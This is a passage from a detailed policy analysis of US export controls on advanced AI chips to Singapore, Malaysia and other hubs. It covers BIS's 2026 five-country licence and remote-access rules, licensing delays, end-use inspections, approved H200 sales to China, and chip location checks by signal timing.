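Some of the trade does pass through Singapore, however. In February 2025 the trade ministry said that the rest of the revenue billed there involved no physical shipments into the country, but in November 2026 Wong said, "A lot of that is transshipped through Singapore, or moved directly to other countries" (CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). The two statements are compatible if the ministry did not count transshipment as a shipment "into" Singapore. Customs officers can inspect transshipped goods, so the lack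 of a permit for that part of the trade is a policy choice.

| | United States | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the hub | Needs local help to stop them, even if they lack an American licence | Can hold chips that lack a permit | Can act if the chips are on its own list or the papers are false |
| Chips that a hub company buys and has delivered elsewhere | Can refuse a licence if the destination needs one | Cannot use the directive | Has no cargo to inspect, but can investigate fraud |
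| Data centres in the hub | Needs local consent to inspect | Can inspect | Can inspect |
| Main gap in information | Where the chips went after delivery | Who imported them | What happened to them abroad |

Unlike either hub, the United States can also stop a suspicious buyer's supply before the chips leave the maker. The hubs can search premises and arrest people, but they depend partly on American records to know where to look. Singapore asked for some of that information in the Megaspeed investigation, and Wong said "not all of it was forthcoming". Johari wanted the shipping manifests before he would accept that any data-centre tenant had re-exported chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

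### What the two governments want

Singapore's ministers say they want reliable access to advanced chips and a reputation as an honest place to do business. The country's trade is three times its gross domestic product, so extra checks on cargo would be costly. Most of its own demand for advanced chips comes from American cloud companies, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with the United States.

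Malaysia says it will not let anyone use it to get around export controls, but it also wants to protect its data-centre boom. In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved, or RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, but China invested around RM38 billion, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Malaysia is also negotiating with Washington to keep American tariffs on its goods at or below 19%. It can satisfy the Americans fairly cheaply by policing chips that leave the country, while asking data centres to name their Chinese customers could cost it much more.

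## The 2026 chip licence rule for five countries

Malaysia's permit applies when chips leave the country, and Singapore has no such permit. On 19 November 2026 BIS added an American licence requirement that applies earlier, when anyone sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement does not apply if the recipient is American.

BIS imposed this requirement through an interim final rule, a kind of regulation that binds companies while the public is still commenting on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, tightens the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and repeals most of the worldwide rule of 2025. (It calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", in line with an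 executive order.)

American officials had considered a narrower version more than a year earlier. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, and planned to issue it together with the formal repeal of the worldwide rule. The draft would have let companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping there without a licence for a few months. Malaysia introduced its own permit within two weeks of the report, and the Commerce Department never adopted the draft. It did not cover Singapore, although the department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, since 2024.

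The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations but did not write the final version of the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) presents this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS, which now has to decide on the licence applications, may therefore have had doubts about requiring them.

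### What needs a licence

The requirement covers advanced data-centre chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

BIS requires a licence to export the chips from the United States, to re-export them from another foreign country, or to transfer them within one of the five countries. Unlike Title III of the 2010 Act, the rule applies to a dealer in Germany who sends advanced chips to Singapore. Building the chips into a foreign server first does not avoid the licence requirement, because chips under American jurisdiction stay under it when a manufacturer puts them in a foreign-made product (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

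In the earlier motor controller example, a distributor sold to a trading company across town. If the goods had been advanced chips and the town had been in Malaysia, the control on domestic transfers would now require him to have an American licence for that sale. If he sold without one, American officials would still have trouble detecting the sale, but they could hold him responsible without proving that he knew the trading company's plans.

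Most licence exceptions are unavailable, but the one for chip factories and warehouses remains. This matters in Southeast Asia, where the electronics industry does much of its assembly.

BIS released the text a few days before it took effect, whereas the worldwide rule had given exporters four months. This left buyers little time to stockpile chips, although anyone who had read about the draft in 2025 had been warned. Goods already in transit did not need a new licence if they arrived within 30 days of publication.

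### How officials decide

BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case. According to the National Law Review, officials consider American security and foreign policy, how effective each country's export controls are, and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

An applicant has no control over the last two. If Singapore cooperates with American inspectors and Thailand does not, identical data centres in the two countries could get different licensing decisions. This gives each government a reason to improve its controls, because its companies could then get chips more easily. Malaysia can point to its July 2025 permit, but BIS could reply that Malaysia does not know who imports the chips.

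Case-by-case review is also less favourable than the policy for some countries that look riskier. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS presumes approval for country groups D:1 and D:4 and for the Emirates. A university in Kazakhstan therefore starts from a better position than one in Singapore. Officials also review sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, so a Singaporean company that wants H200s has no formal advantage over a Chinese one. Outcomes may differ a good deal in practice, since officials have wide discretion under either policy.

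### An American cloud company

Suppose an American cloud company wants 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, in 250 servers, for its data centre in Johor. It needs no licence under the five-country requirement, because BIS exempts recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided the supplier files monthly reports.

If the servers leave on 2 March 2027, the report is due on 1 April, the first business day of the next month. It must include:

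- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the export control classification, product name and stock number;
- the chips' TPP and quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

The supplier reports after the sale, so officials cannot use the report to stop the shipment, but they can use it later to check what should be in the data centre. Licence applications and monthly reports together should give BIS a fairly complete record of lawful new deliveries to Malaysia. BIS could share this record with Malaysia's trade minister, who needs it and has asked Washington for a list of importers.

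The exclusion makes sense because large American cloud companies are unlikely to smuggle chips and, at least in Singapore, account for most of the demand. But it depends on where a company has its headquarters, which no official checks before the chips leave. A smuggler might rent an office in Texas, present it as the headquarters of his Thai company's parent, and order chips without a licence. A supplier who looked into the parent would probably become suspicious. If the supplier was complicit, as some of Super Micro's staff allegedly were, the report would repeat the order's false claim about the headquarters.

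If the American company sells 50 of the servers to a Malaysian company two years later, it needs a licence, because the sale is a transfer within Malaysia to a recipient that is not American.

### A Malaysian operator

A Malaysian data-centre company that wants the same 250 servers has to wait for a licence. Officials can ask whether it has a building, an electricity contract and customers, and can refuse if the answers are inconsistent. These checks might have exposed the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case.

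The main problem for an honest operator is that it may have to sign contracts for power and construction before it knows whether it will get chips. A nearby American competitor does not face that risk, so customers have a reason to prefer the American company even if it charges more. BIS may see that as an advantage, because it can supervise American companies more easily, but a Malaysian government trying to build a domestic industry probably would not.

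Once the chips arrive, the operator needs another licence to resell them in Malaysia. It can keep them in its own data centre and rent them out, because the five-country requirement applies to where the chips go and who receives them. Officials could write limits on users into the operator's licence, but they would have to do so one licence at a time.

### A trader who resells

A Singaporean trader orders 40 servers for stock, without a buyer in mind. Before November 2026, he could have received them without a licence. Now his supplier has to apply for one, and officials have little reason to approve an application that does not name the end user.

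A smuggler can invent a user. If he names a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, officials have to contact the hospital or look for signs that it has no room for 320 chips. If they approve the sale because of a forged letter, he receives the servers lawfully and can ship them to China as before. That shipment breaks the same American law that it would have broken in 2025.

The trader can also order through an associate in a country where no licence is needed, such as the Philippines or India, which are in none of the country groups covered by the chip rules. The associate would need a licence to send the servers on to Singapore, but the trader no longer needs them there, since his customer is in China.

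### Renting chips instead of moving them

None of these three buyers has to send a chip to China for a Chinese company to use it. In the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), lawyers write that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. They think some chips were probably smuggled to China, but they ask why companies would bother smuggling when they could apparently rent the chips' computing power to Chinese customers legally.

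Companies had grounds for that belief because BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

A licence requirement for Malaysia cannot close this route by itself, because American companies are exempt, earlier chips have already crossed the border, and a Chinese tenant could rent in Japan instead. BIS therefore added a second control, which applies to data centres in every foreign country.

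Sellers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The control also covers companies headquartered in Macau or elsewhere in group D:5, and any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Officials review applications case by case.

The American cloud company in Johor is exempt from the five-country requirement but not from this one. If it rents 500 of its 2,000 B200s to a Chinese company, it provides 18 million TPP and needs a licence. The Malaysian operator would also need a licence for such a rental, so it would have to satisfy BIS about both the destination and the tenant.

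As the National Law Review points out, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. So a Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor might be able to rent the same number in Virginia, unless another law prevents it. American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia without asking a foreign government.

### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

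The threshold equals 758 Nvidia H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s. At the earlier estimates of price and power, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million and their servers would draw roughly one megawatt. That is about a tenth of the size at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny in its May 2025 guidance. The threshold is less than half what the worldwide rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

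Together, 758 H100s could in theory perform about 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, they would take just over two years to complete 10^26 operations, the training threshold for the repealed controls on model weights. Real training runs reach well under half the theoretical speed, so the training would take more than four years. A company limited to 758 H100s could not train a leading model in a commercially useful time, though it could train smaller ones or run a finished model for many customers.

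BIS also counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and work as one. A cloud company therefore cannot stay below the limit by splitting a tenant's 1,000 H100s equally between linked sites in Johor and Jakarta.

But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. No operator would exceed the limit, and the company would have 7,000 chips. This would not work well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the sites would not be connected. It would work much better for running a model, since each site can answer its own users' requests.

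Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also does not clearly say whether operators must add together the chips rented by separate customers. If eight unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one data centre, they exceed the limit together, though each is far below it. Requiring operators to combine them would affect many more data centres, including some whose customers are all small.

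### What a seller has to find out

The data-centre control depends on the seller's knowledge, which was the weak point of earlier controls on users and uses. BIS has tried to make it harder for a seller to remain ignorant.

A chip supplier must get information from the foreign data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. In its 2025 guidance, BIS treated a failure to answer as only a warning sign.

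The checks also extend to customers' customers. A data centre might rent chips to a Singaporean developer that trains a model for a Chinese company or provides models to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the access counts towards the limit in both cases. Existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask about such clients, so the firm expects companies will have to renegotiate some of those contracts.

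This could be hard to apply to ordinary business. A Singaporean company might train a translation model for 50 clients, one of them a Chinese airline. The data centre's operator does not deal with the airline and may never have heard of it. If BIS pursued such cases, many operators would probably refuse any customer with Chinese business, including customers whose work has no military value.

The one exception is for computing power used only in "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. BIS considers these systems a smaller security threat. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate text, images or software.

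The exception spares large Chinese internet companies some disruption, but it is difficult to police because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. An operator who sees only how much electricity a tenant uses may be unable to tell these uses apart, so someone would have to examine the software or restrict what the tenant can run.

### When the tenant changes

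A control on sales would miss a data centre that imported its chips honestly and found a Chinese tenant a year later. BIS therefore treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The operator needs a licence before it lets the tenant use more than 12 million TPP, even though the chips stay in the same rack and belong to the same company. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone who has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

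Existing arrangements are protected only temporarily. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", though lawyers at several firms assume that it means the same 12 million TPP.

An operator that misses the deadline because BIS has not decided must either cut off a customer, who may sue for breach of contract, or keep serving the customer and risk losing access to new chips. That risk is serious for a company that has to replace its hardware every few years, but much less so for one that plans to run its present servers until they wear out.

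### BIS's account of the older rule

BIS also says that many of these arrangements were already illegal. Since 2023 it has required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the new rule's preamble, BIS argues that this requirement always covered sales on behalf of a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

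The older requirement and the new one therefore cover different data centres, as these examples show.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Older requirement (over half the capacity) | New requirement (over 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 (6.3 million TPP) | Applies | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 500 (7.9 million TPP) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Does not apply | Applies |
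| 10,000 | 6,000 (95 million TPP) | Applies | Applies |

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable. The wording partly supports BIS, since supplying something "for" a company can mean more than supplying it "to" that company. If a Chinese company paid for servers in Johor and used all of them, it is natural to say the seller supplied them for that company.

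But BIS's conduct at the time suggests otherwise. It advised that cloud services fell outside the EAR, and in 2023 it was still asking providers about possible customer checks. It probably would not have needed to ask such a general question if it thought the main form of remote access already required a licence. A seller in 2023 also could not have guessed that the threshold was 50%.

A company that rented most of a data centre to a Chinese tenant now has to decide whether to report itself. If it does, it may admit to breaking a rule that a court would have read differently. If it does not, it could face a harsher penalty later and perhaps be refused its next licence. Fear of these penalties may be enough for BIS to enforce its reading without ever defending it in court.

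### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, so the legal dispute is whether BIS has regulated the use of goods, which it has long done, or the service itself.

In BIS's favour, the new control formally applies to chips. Suppliers need permission to send them to a certain kind of user, much as older rules restrict goods for weapons programmes. BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. If a government may block chip shipments to a missile factory, it can presumably also block shipments to a data centre that works for the factory.

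However, WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. It has not become law. The bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since members of Congress might have supported it only to remove doubt, but it does make BIS's present confidence harder to explain.

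BIS's argument is strongest when someone ships new chips to a data centre with a known Chinese tenant. It is much weaker when a foreign operator has owned its chips for years and changes only its tenant, because BIS has to describe a rental contract as a transfer of hardware. The argument looks weakest for the 90-day deadline. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

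A successful challenge to the data-centre control would not necessarily invalidate the five-country licence. BIS has required licences by destination for decades, and nobody seriously doubts that it can do so for Malaysia. But without the data-centre control, the licence would lose most of its protection against remote use. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export rules from most of the usual court review of regulations, so companies may have to wait for an enforcement case to challenge the control.

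### Chips designed in the five countries

Chinese companies can also get advanced computing power by designing their own chips and having a foreign factory make them, and the rule deals with this route. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory or a packaging company can show otherwise. BIS has now removed two ways of showing this when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries.

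A Singaporean company designing a chip for medical scanners could have more trouble getting it made, even if the company never buys an Nvidia chip. The National Law Review says that such a designer will generally need to be approved or authorised. BIS may worry that Chinese companies will use designers in the five countries as fronts, as they could use data centres there.

A separate provision requires a licence for certain advanced chips going to any destination, not just the five countries, if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

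### Why these five countries

BIS gives the same reason for including all five countries, a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion. The case is strongest for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where the buyers in the largest alleged diversion schemes operated. Unlike in 2023, BIS has chosen the countries because of chip diversion itself.

Indonesia's inclusion is easier to explain by its imports and location than by known cases of diversion. If BIS had left it out, companies in Singapore could have moved their orders across the strait. Covering Indonesia in advance makes that harder, but it also burdens Indonesian companies because of what others might do.

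Unlike the other four countries, Brazil does not appear in any of the main public cases of chip smuggling. Smugglers could still use it despite the distance, because they can afford to fly servers through São Paulo. BIS may also have intelligence that it cannot publish, but without such evidence it is hard to see why Brazil presents a greater risk than India or the Philippines. The case for the rule would be stronger if BIS published figures for each country, such as how many chips inspectors had failed to find.

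Smugglers can also see which countries are missing from the list. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they moved about 23,000 chips a month in 2025. If half of that trade shifted to a new hub and BIS took six months to respond, about 70,000 chips would get through in the meantime.

BIS has prepared for this by making it easier to add countries. The Commerce Secretary can designate one after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so neither can delay the decision by refusing to be consulted. The EU, by contrast, needs all 27 governments to agree before it bars goods from a hub. How quickly BIS acts will still depend on how soon it notices a change. A new hub that took 10,000 extra chips a month would need more than 12 megawatts of new server capacity each month, which should be easy to spot in a country with few data centres. In India, officials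 might mistake the same orders for ordinary growth in an already large and expanding industry.

Governments that tolerate evasion also face possible import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status under American export controls. BIS could blacklist foreign companies involved in evasion or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysia badly, since it is already negotiating with Washington over tariffs. They might also worry a government that buys few chips and would hardly notice a licence requirement. In 2007 BIS got the Emirates to act by threatening to list them, whereas this time it has listed five countries and threatened others with harsher measures.

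### The first weeks

Singapore responded to the November measures mainly by offering to help with American checks, and Malaysia by asking for the names of importers. Neither response commits the government to a new control on chips, but both would make BIS's reviews more accurate. They are also in the governments' interests, because BIS considers a government's cooperation when it decides on its companies' applications.

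For companies, the data-centre control may matter more than the licence for new shipments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the rule the most significant expansion of advanced-computing export controls under the Trump administration. WilmerHale considered the 12 million TPP threshold notably low, and Morrison Foerster listed it among the main points companies should consider commenting on. American operators, the rule's main beneficiaries, also have reason for caution because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the President has talked about possible restrictions on their data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

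The possible cost to Malaysia can only be estimated roughly. The industry estimates that about 700 megawatts of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If a tenth of that powers controlled chips, and an eight-chip server uses 10 kilowatts, those 70 megawatts would run about 56,000 chips. Renting them out at $2 an hour each would bring in almost $1 billion a year.

Malaysia would lose that amount only if BIS refused every licence and operators found no other tenants. If operators replaced half the business, the loss would be about $500 million a year. But if controlled chips used 30% of the capacity instead of 10%, these figures would triple. The estimate also leaves out data centres that investors decide not to build, which could be the larger loss in the long run.

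As of 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after the rule took effect, BIS does not appear to have announced any licences under it, or any delay or amendment to it. Suppliers' first monthly reports were due that day. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Operators of existing data centres must comply four weeks later, which leaves BIS little time to change the threshold before then.

It is too early to measure any effect on diversion. Chips that smugglers bought before 19 November can still reach China, and shipments already under way had until December to arrive. A fall in deliveries to Malaysia this winter could mean that officials were stopping smugglers, honest buyers were waiting for licences, or Chinese tenants had cancelled their contracts. To distinguish between these explanations, analysts would need to know what happened to buyers who were refused licences, whether orders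 rose in neighbouring countries, and whether smuggled chips became harder to find in China.

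## Licence processing, inspections and checks on chip location

A licence requirement prevents diversion only if officials examine applications properly and someone can later check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. BIS was struggling with its workload even before November 2026, when it took on licensing for chip sales to five more countries.

### From application to decision

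*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sets out the legal timetable. An exporter applies through BIS's online system, and BIS has nine days for a first review. BIS may refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second, more senior one. BIS must decide within 90 days of receiving the application or refer it to the President. The clock stops only in a few situations, such as while officials wait for the exporter to answer a question.

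Each department makes its own recommendation to approve the application, refuse it or return it without action. In principle, an analyst at the Defense Department can catch a front company that BIS missed. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information, which BIS kept in several classified and unclassified systems. Their officials also said BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations on both points.

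The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (Transport Topics, 2026) reported that in fiscal year 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them. The 2025 report gives no overall refusal rate. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the legal limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews.

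### Why exporters report longer waits

CSIS surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026. Of those who answered, 56% said their applications took more than 180 days on average, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Firms for which China was a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for other firms.

The survey has obvious weaknesses, which CSIS acknowledges. It had only 31 substantive responses, it reached firms through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were more likely to reply. But the official average could understate the problem, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. If officials decide 900 easy applications in 40 days each and leave 100 difficult ones undecided for a year, the average for that year is 40 days. The US-China Business Council's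 *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some applications have been pending for one to two years.

Nobody outside the government seems to know how many applications are waiting. Officials told Reuters in August 2025 that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received and processed.

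Part of the delay may come from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reported that he personally screens every licence application, according to one current and two former BIS employees who spoke to the broadcaster NPR. If he spent five minutes on each of 30,500 applications, he would need about 2,500 hours a year, more than a full-time job. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS survey, attributes the delay to unclear China policy and heavy staff turnover.

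For a chip buyer, a long wait for a licence can be almost as bad as a refusal. The Malaysian operator in the earlier example wanted 2,000 chips. If it could rent out all of them around the clock at $2 an hour each, a six-month delay would cost it about $17 million in rental income.

### Staff and officers abroad

BIS has grown, but mostly outside licence review. GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but the division that reviews licences grew only from 217 positions to 218. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks and similar technology from foreign adversaries. Warren's letter says that the Commerce Department has since lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, so it does not show how many licensing officers BIS has lost.

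The government now wants a large increase in enforcement staff.

| | 2024 or 2025 | July 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The later figures come from Kessler (2026), who told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The figure of 12 officers abroad is from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The request also includes 38 engineers who would help with licence decisions and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers would be useful, since exporters told CSIS that BIS lacked staff who understood semiconductors. But most of the new posts are for investigating violations, while the five-country rule mainly adds applications to review.

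*The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an undated article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have sent more people since then.

### Checks before and after shipment

BIS officers abroad carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to find out whether they are genuine and are using the goods as promised. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 after the goods had arrived and only 54 before it decided on a licence.

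BIS makes roughly one prior visit for every 565 applications. Most applications do not need one, because the buyer is well known or the goods are not very sensitive. But the best argument for requiring licences for exports to Thailand or Malaysia is that officials can inspect a data centre before the chips leave, and BIS hardly ever does this now. If the new rule brings in 500 applications a year and officials visit the site for a fifth of them, they will make 100 visits a year, nearly twice as many as they made worldwide in 2025.

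Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks, or some 1,620. If 12 officers were posted throughout the year, each made an average of about 135 checks. A trader's storeroom might take an hour to inspect, but a data centre with thousands of servers could take days. The officers also need the host government's consent, which Singapore has offered.

BIS can stop some goods without going abroad, and in fiscal year 2025 it detained 705 shipments and seized 232. These powers are of limited use for chips, because many travel from factories in Taiwan to buyers in Asia without entering an American port.

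### Counting identical chips

An inspector at a hypothetical data centre in Johor, which is supposed to hold 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, would easily notice if half the racks were empty. A smaller shortfall is harder to see, but instead of checking every server, he can choose 60 at random from the list of serial numbers and ask to see them. If 5% of the 1,250 are missing, he has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing server. If 1% are missing, his chance falls to a little under half, although 1% is still about 100 chips, worth $3 million.

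An inspector can check that the servers on site are the right ones only if he has a list of serial numbers. The monthly reports that sellers must now file for American buyers give the model and quantity, but serial numbers do not appear to be required. Without them, an inspector could count the expected 1,250 servers and not know that the operator had borrowed some from another site or filled the gaps with cheaper machines in similar cases. Labels can also be false, so a careful inspector would read each chip's identity electronically.

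Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, warns in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that unless the proposed chip inspections are random or at very short notice, the operator can move incriminating objects before the inspectors arrive. To detect borrowed servers, officials might also have to visit several of a company's sites on the same day, which would be difficult with one or two officers in the region.

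Even a perfect count only establishes where the chips were that day. They could leave the next week.

### Conditions on direct sales to China

Officials can also write conditions into a licence. The most detailed recent example is BIS's January 2026 rule on direct sales to China. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must meet conditions on quantity, customers and testing to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

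The quantity limit is half of what American customers have received, so it rises with every sale in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The introduction to the rule measures this in shipments and the legal text in TPP, but for a single model the two should give the same result. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the limit to keep China's computing capacity below America's and to protect supplies for American buyers, and it has little to do with diversion.

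The customer conditions address diversion more directly. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies from accessing the chips over a network. The exporter must describe this screening and the buyer's physical security to BIS, and list the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application.

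All of this depends on what the Chinese buyer says. BIS promises to check the certifications "routinely", but an American officer would need the Chinese government's permission to inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and software records are easy to edit.

The testing condition is the easiest to enforce because it applies before the chips are exported. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. This prevents an exporter from passing off a better chip as an H200, but it doesn't show who uses the chips later. Because the testing must take place in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to travel through the country, which presumably makes it easier to collect the 25% that President Trump wants the government to receive from these sales.

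### What BIS approved

On 19 November 2026, the day the five-country rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for these sales. Companies normally expect BIS to keep such information confidential, but the committee can release it in the national interest. Between December and May, Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

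To send all of those chips and stay within the 50% limit, the companies would need to have sold about 1.76 million chips of the same models to American customers.

The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies, which together account for 31% of the approved chips, are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who also criticised the Megaspeed listing, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

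Both could be right about the rule, because it bars sales to military users as the EAR define them, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting that definition. A stricter condition would have excluded every company on the list.

Two other companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, are more relevant to diversion. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said both were fake companies and fronts for smuggling. According to Freedom Bunker, New York Times reporters found empty offices at the companies' addresses, along with ownership links to companies under American sanctions. It is not clear from the published accounts whether BIS approved any sales through them. If it did, officials failed to notice an empty office in a case that should have had their full attention. A reviewer with thousands of ordinary applications from Singapore and Malaysia would be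 even less likely to notice one.

Kessler told the committee in July that shipments of the approved chips to China had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s there.

### Whether legal sales reduce smuggling

The argument for selling to China directly is that a company that can buy H200s legally, with a warranty and technical support, has no reason to pay a smuggler. The 879,868 approved chips are enough to matter. Each is at least as powerful as an H100, so together they exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s.

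The United States restricted these chips to limit China's computing power, and smuggling is a problem mainly because it defeats that aim. If 200,000 legal chips replaced 100,000 smuggled ones, smuggling would fall, but China would have 100,000 more chips than before. A fall in smuggling would therefore not by itself mean that the controls were working better, though legal sales might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as revenue or knowing who the buyers are.

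Smugglers can also switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, which China still cannot legally buy. Legal H200s make illegal ones harder to recognise. An H200 in a Chinese data centre used to be evidence of diversion, but now investigators would first have to compare its serial number with the licensed shipments.

There have been too few deliveries to measure the effect yet. Prices would be a reasonable test if sales resumed. If smuggled H200s lost their premium while smuggled Blackwells kept theirs, legal supply would probably be replacing some of the illegal trade in the older chip.

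### Timing a chip's reply

An inspector can visit only one site at a time, but a computer can question thousands of chips in a minute. The signal-timing check that BIS suggested in the worldwide rule of 2025 could work as follows:

1. The maker stores a secret digital key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signature but cannot produce one.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
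3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key.
5. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The signature shows which chip replied, so one chip cannot answer for another.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres. Half of that was the outward journey, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away:

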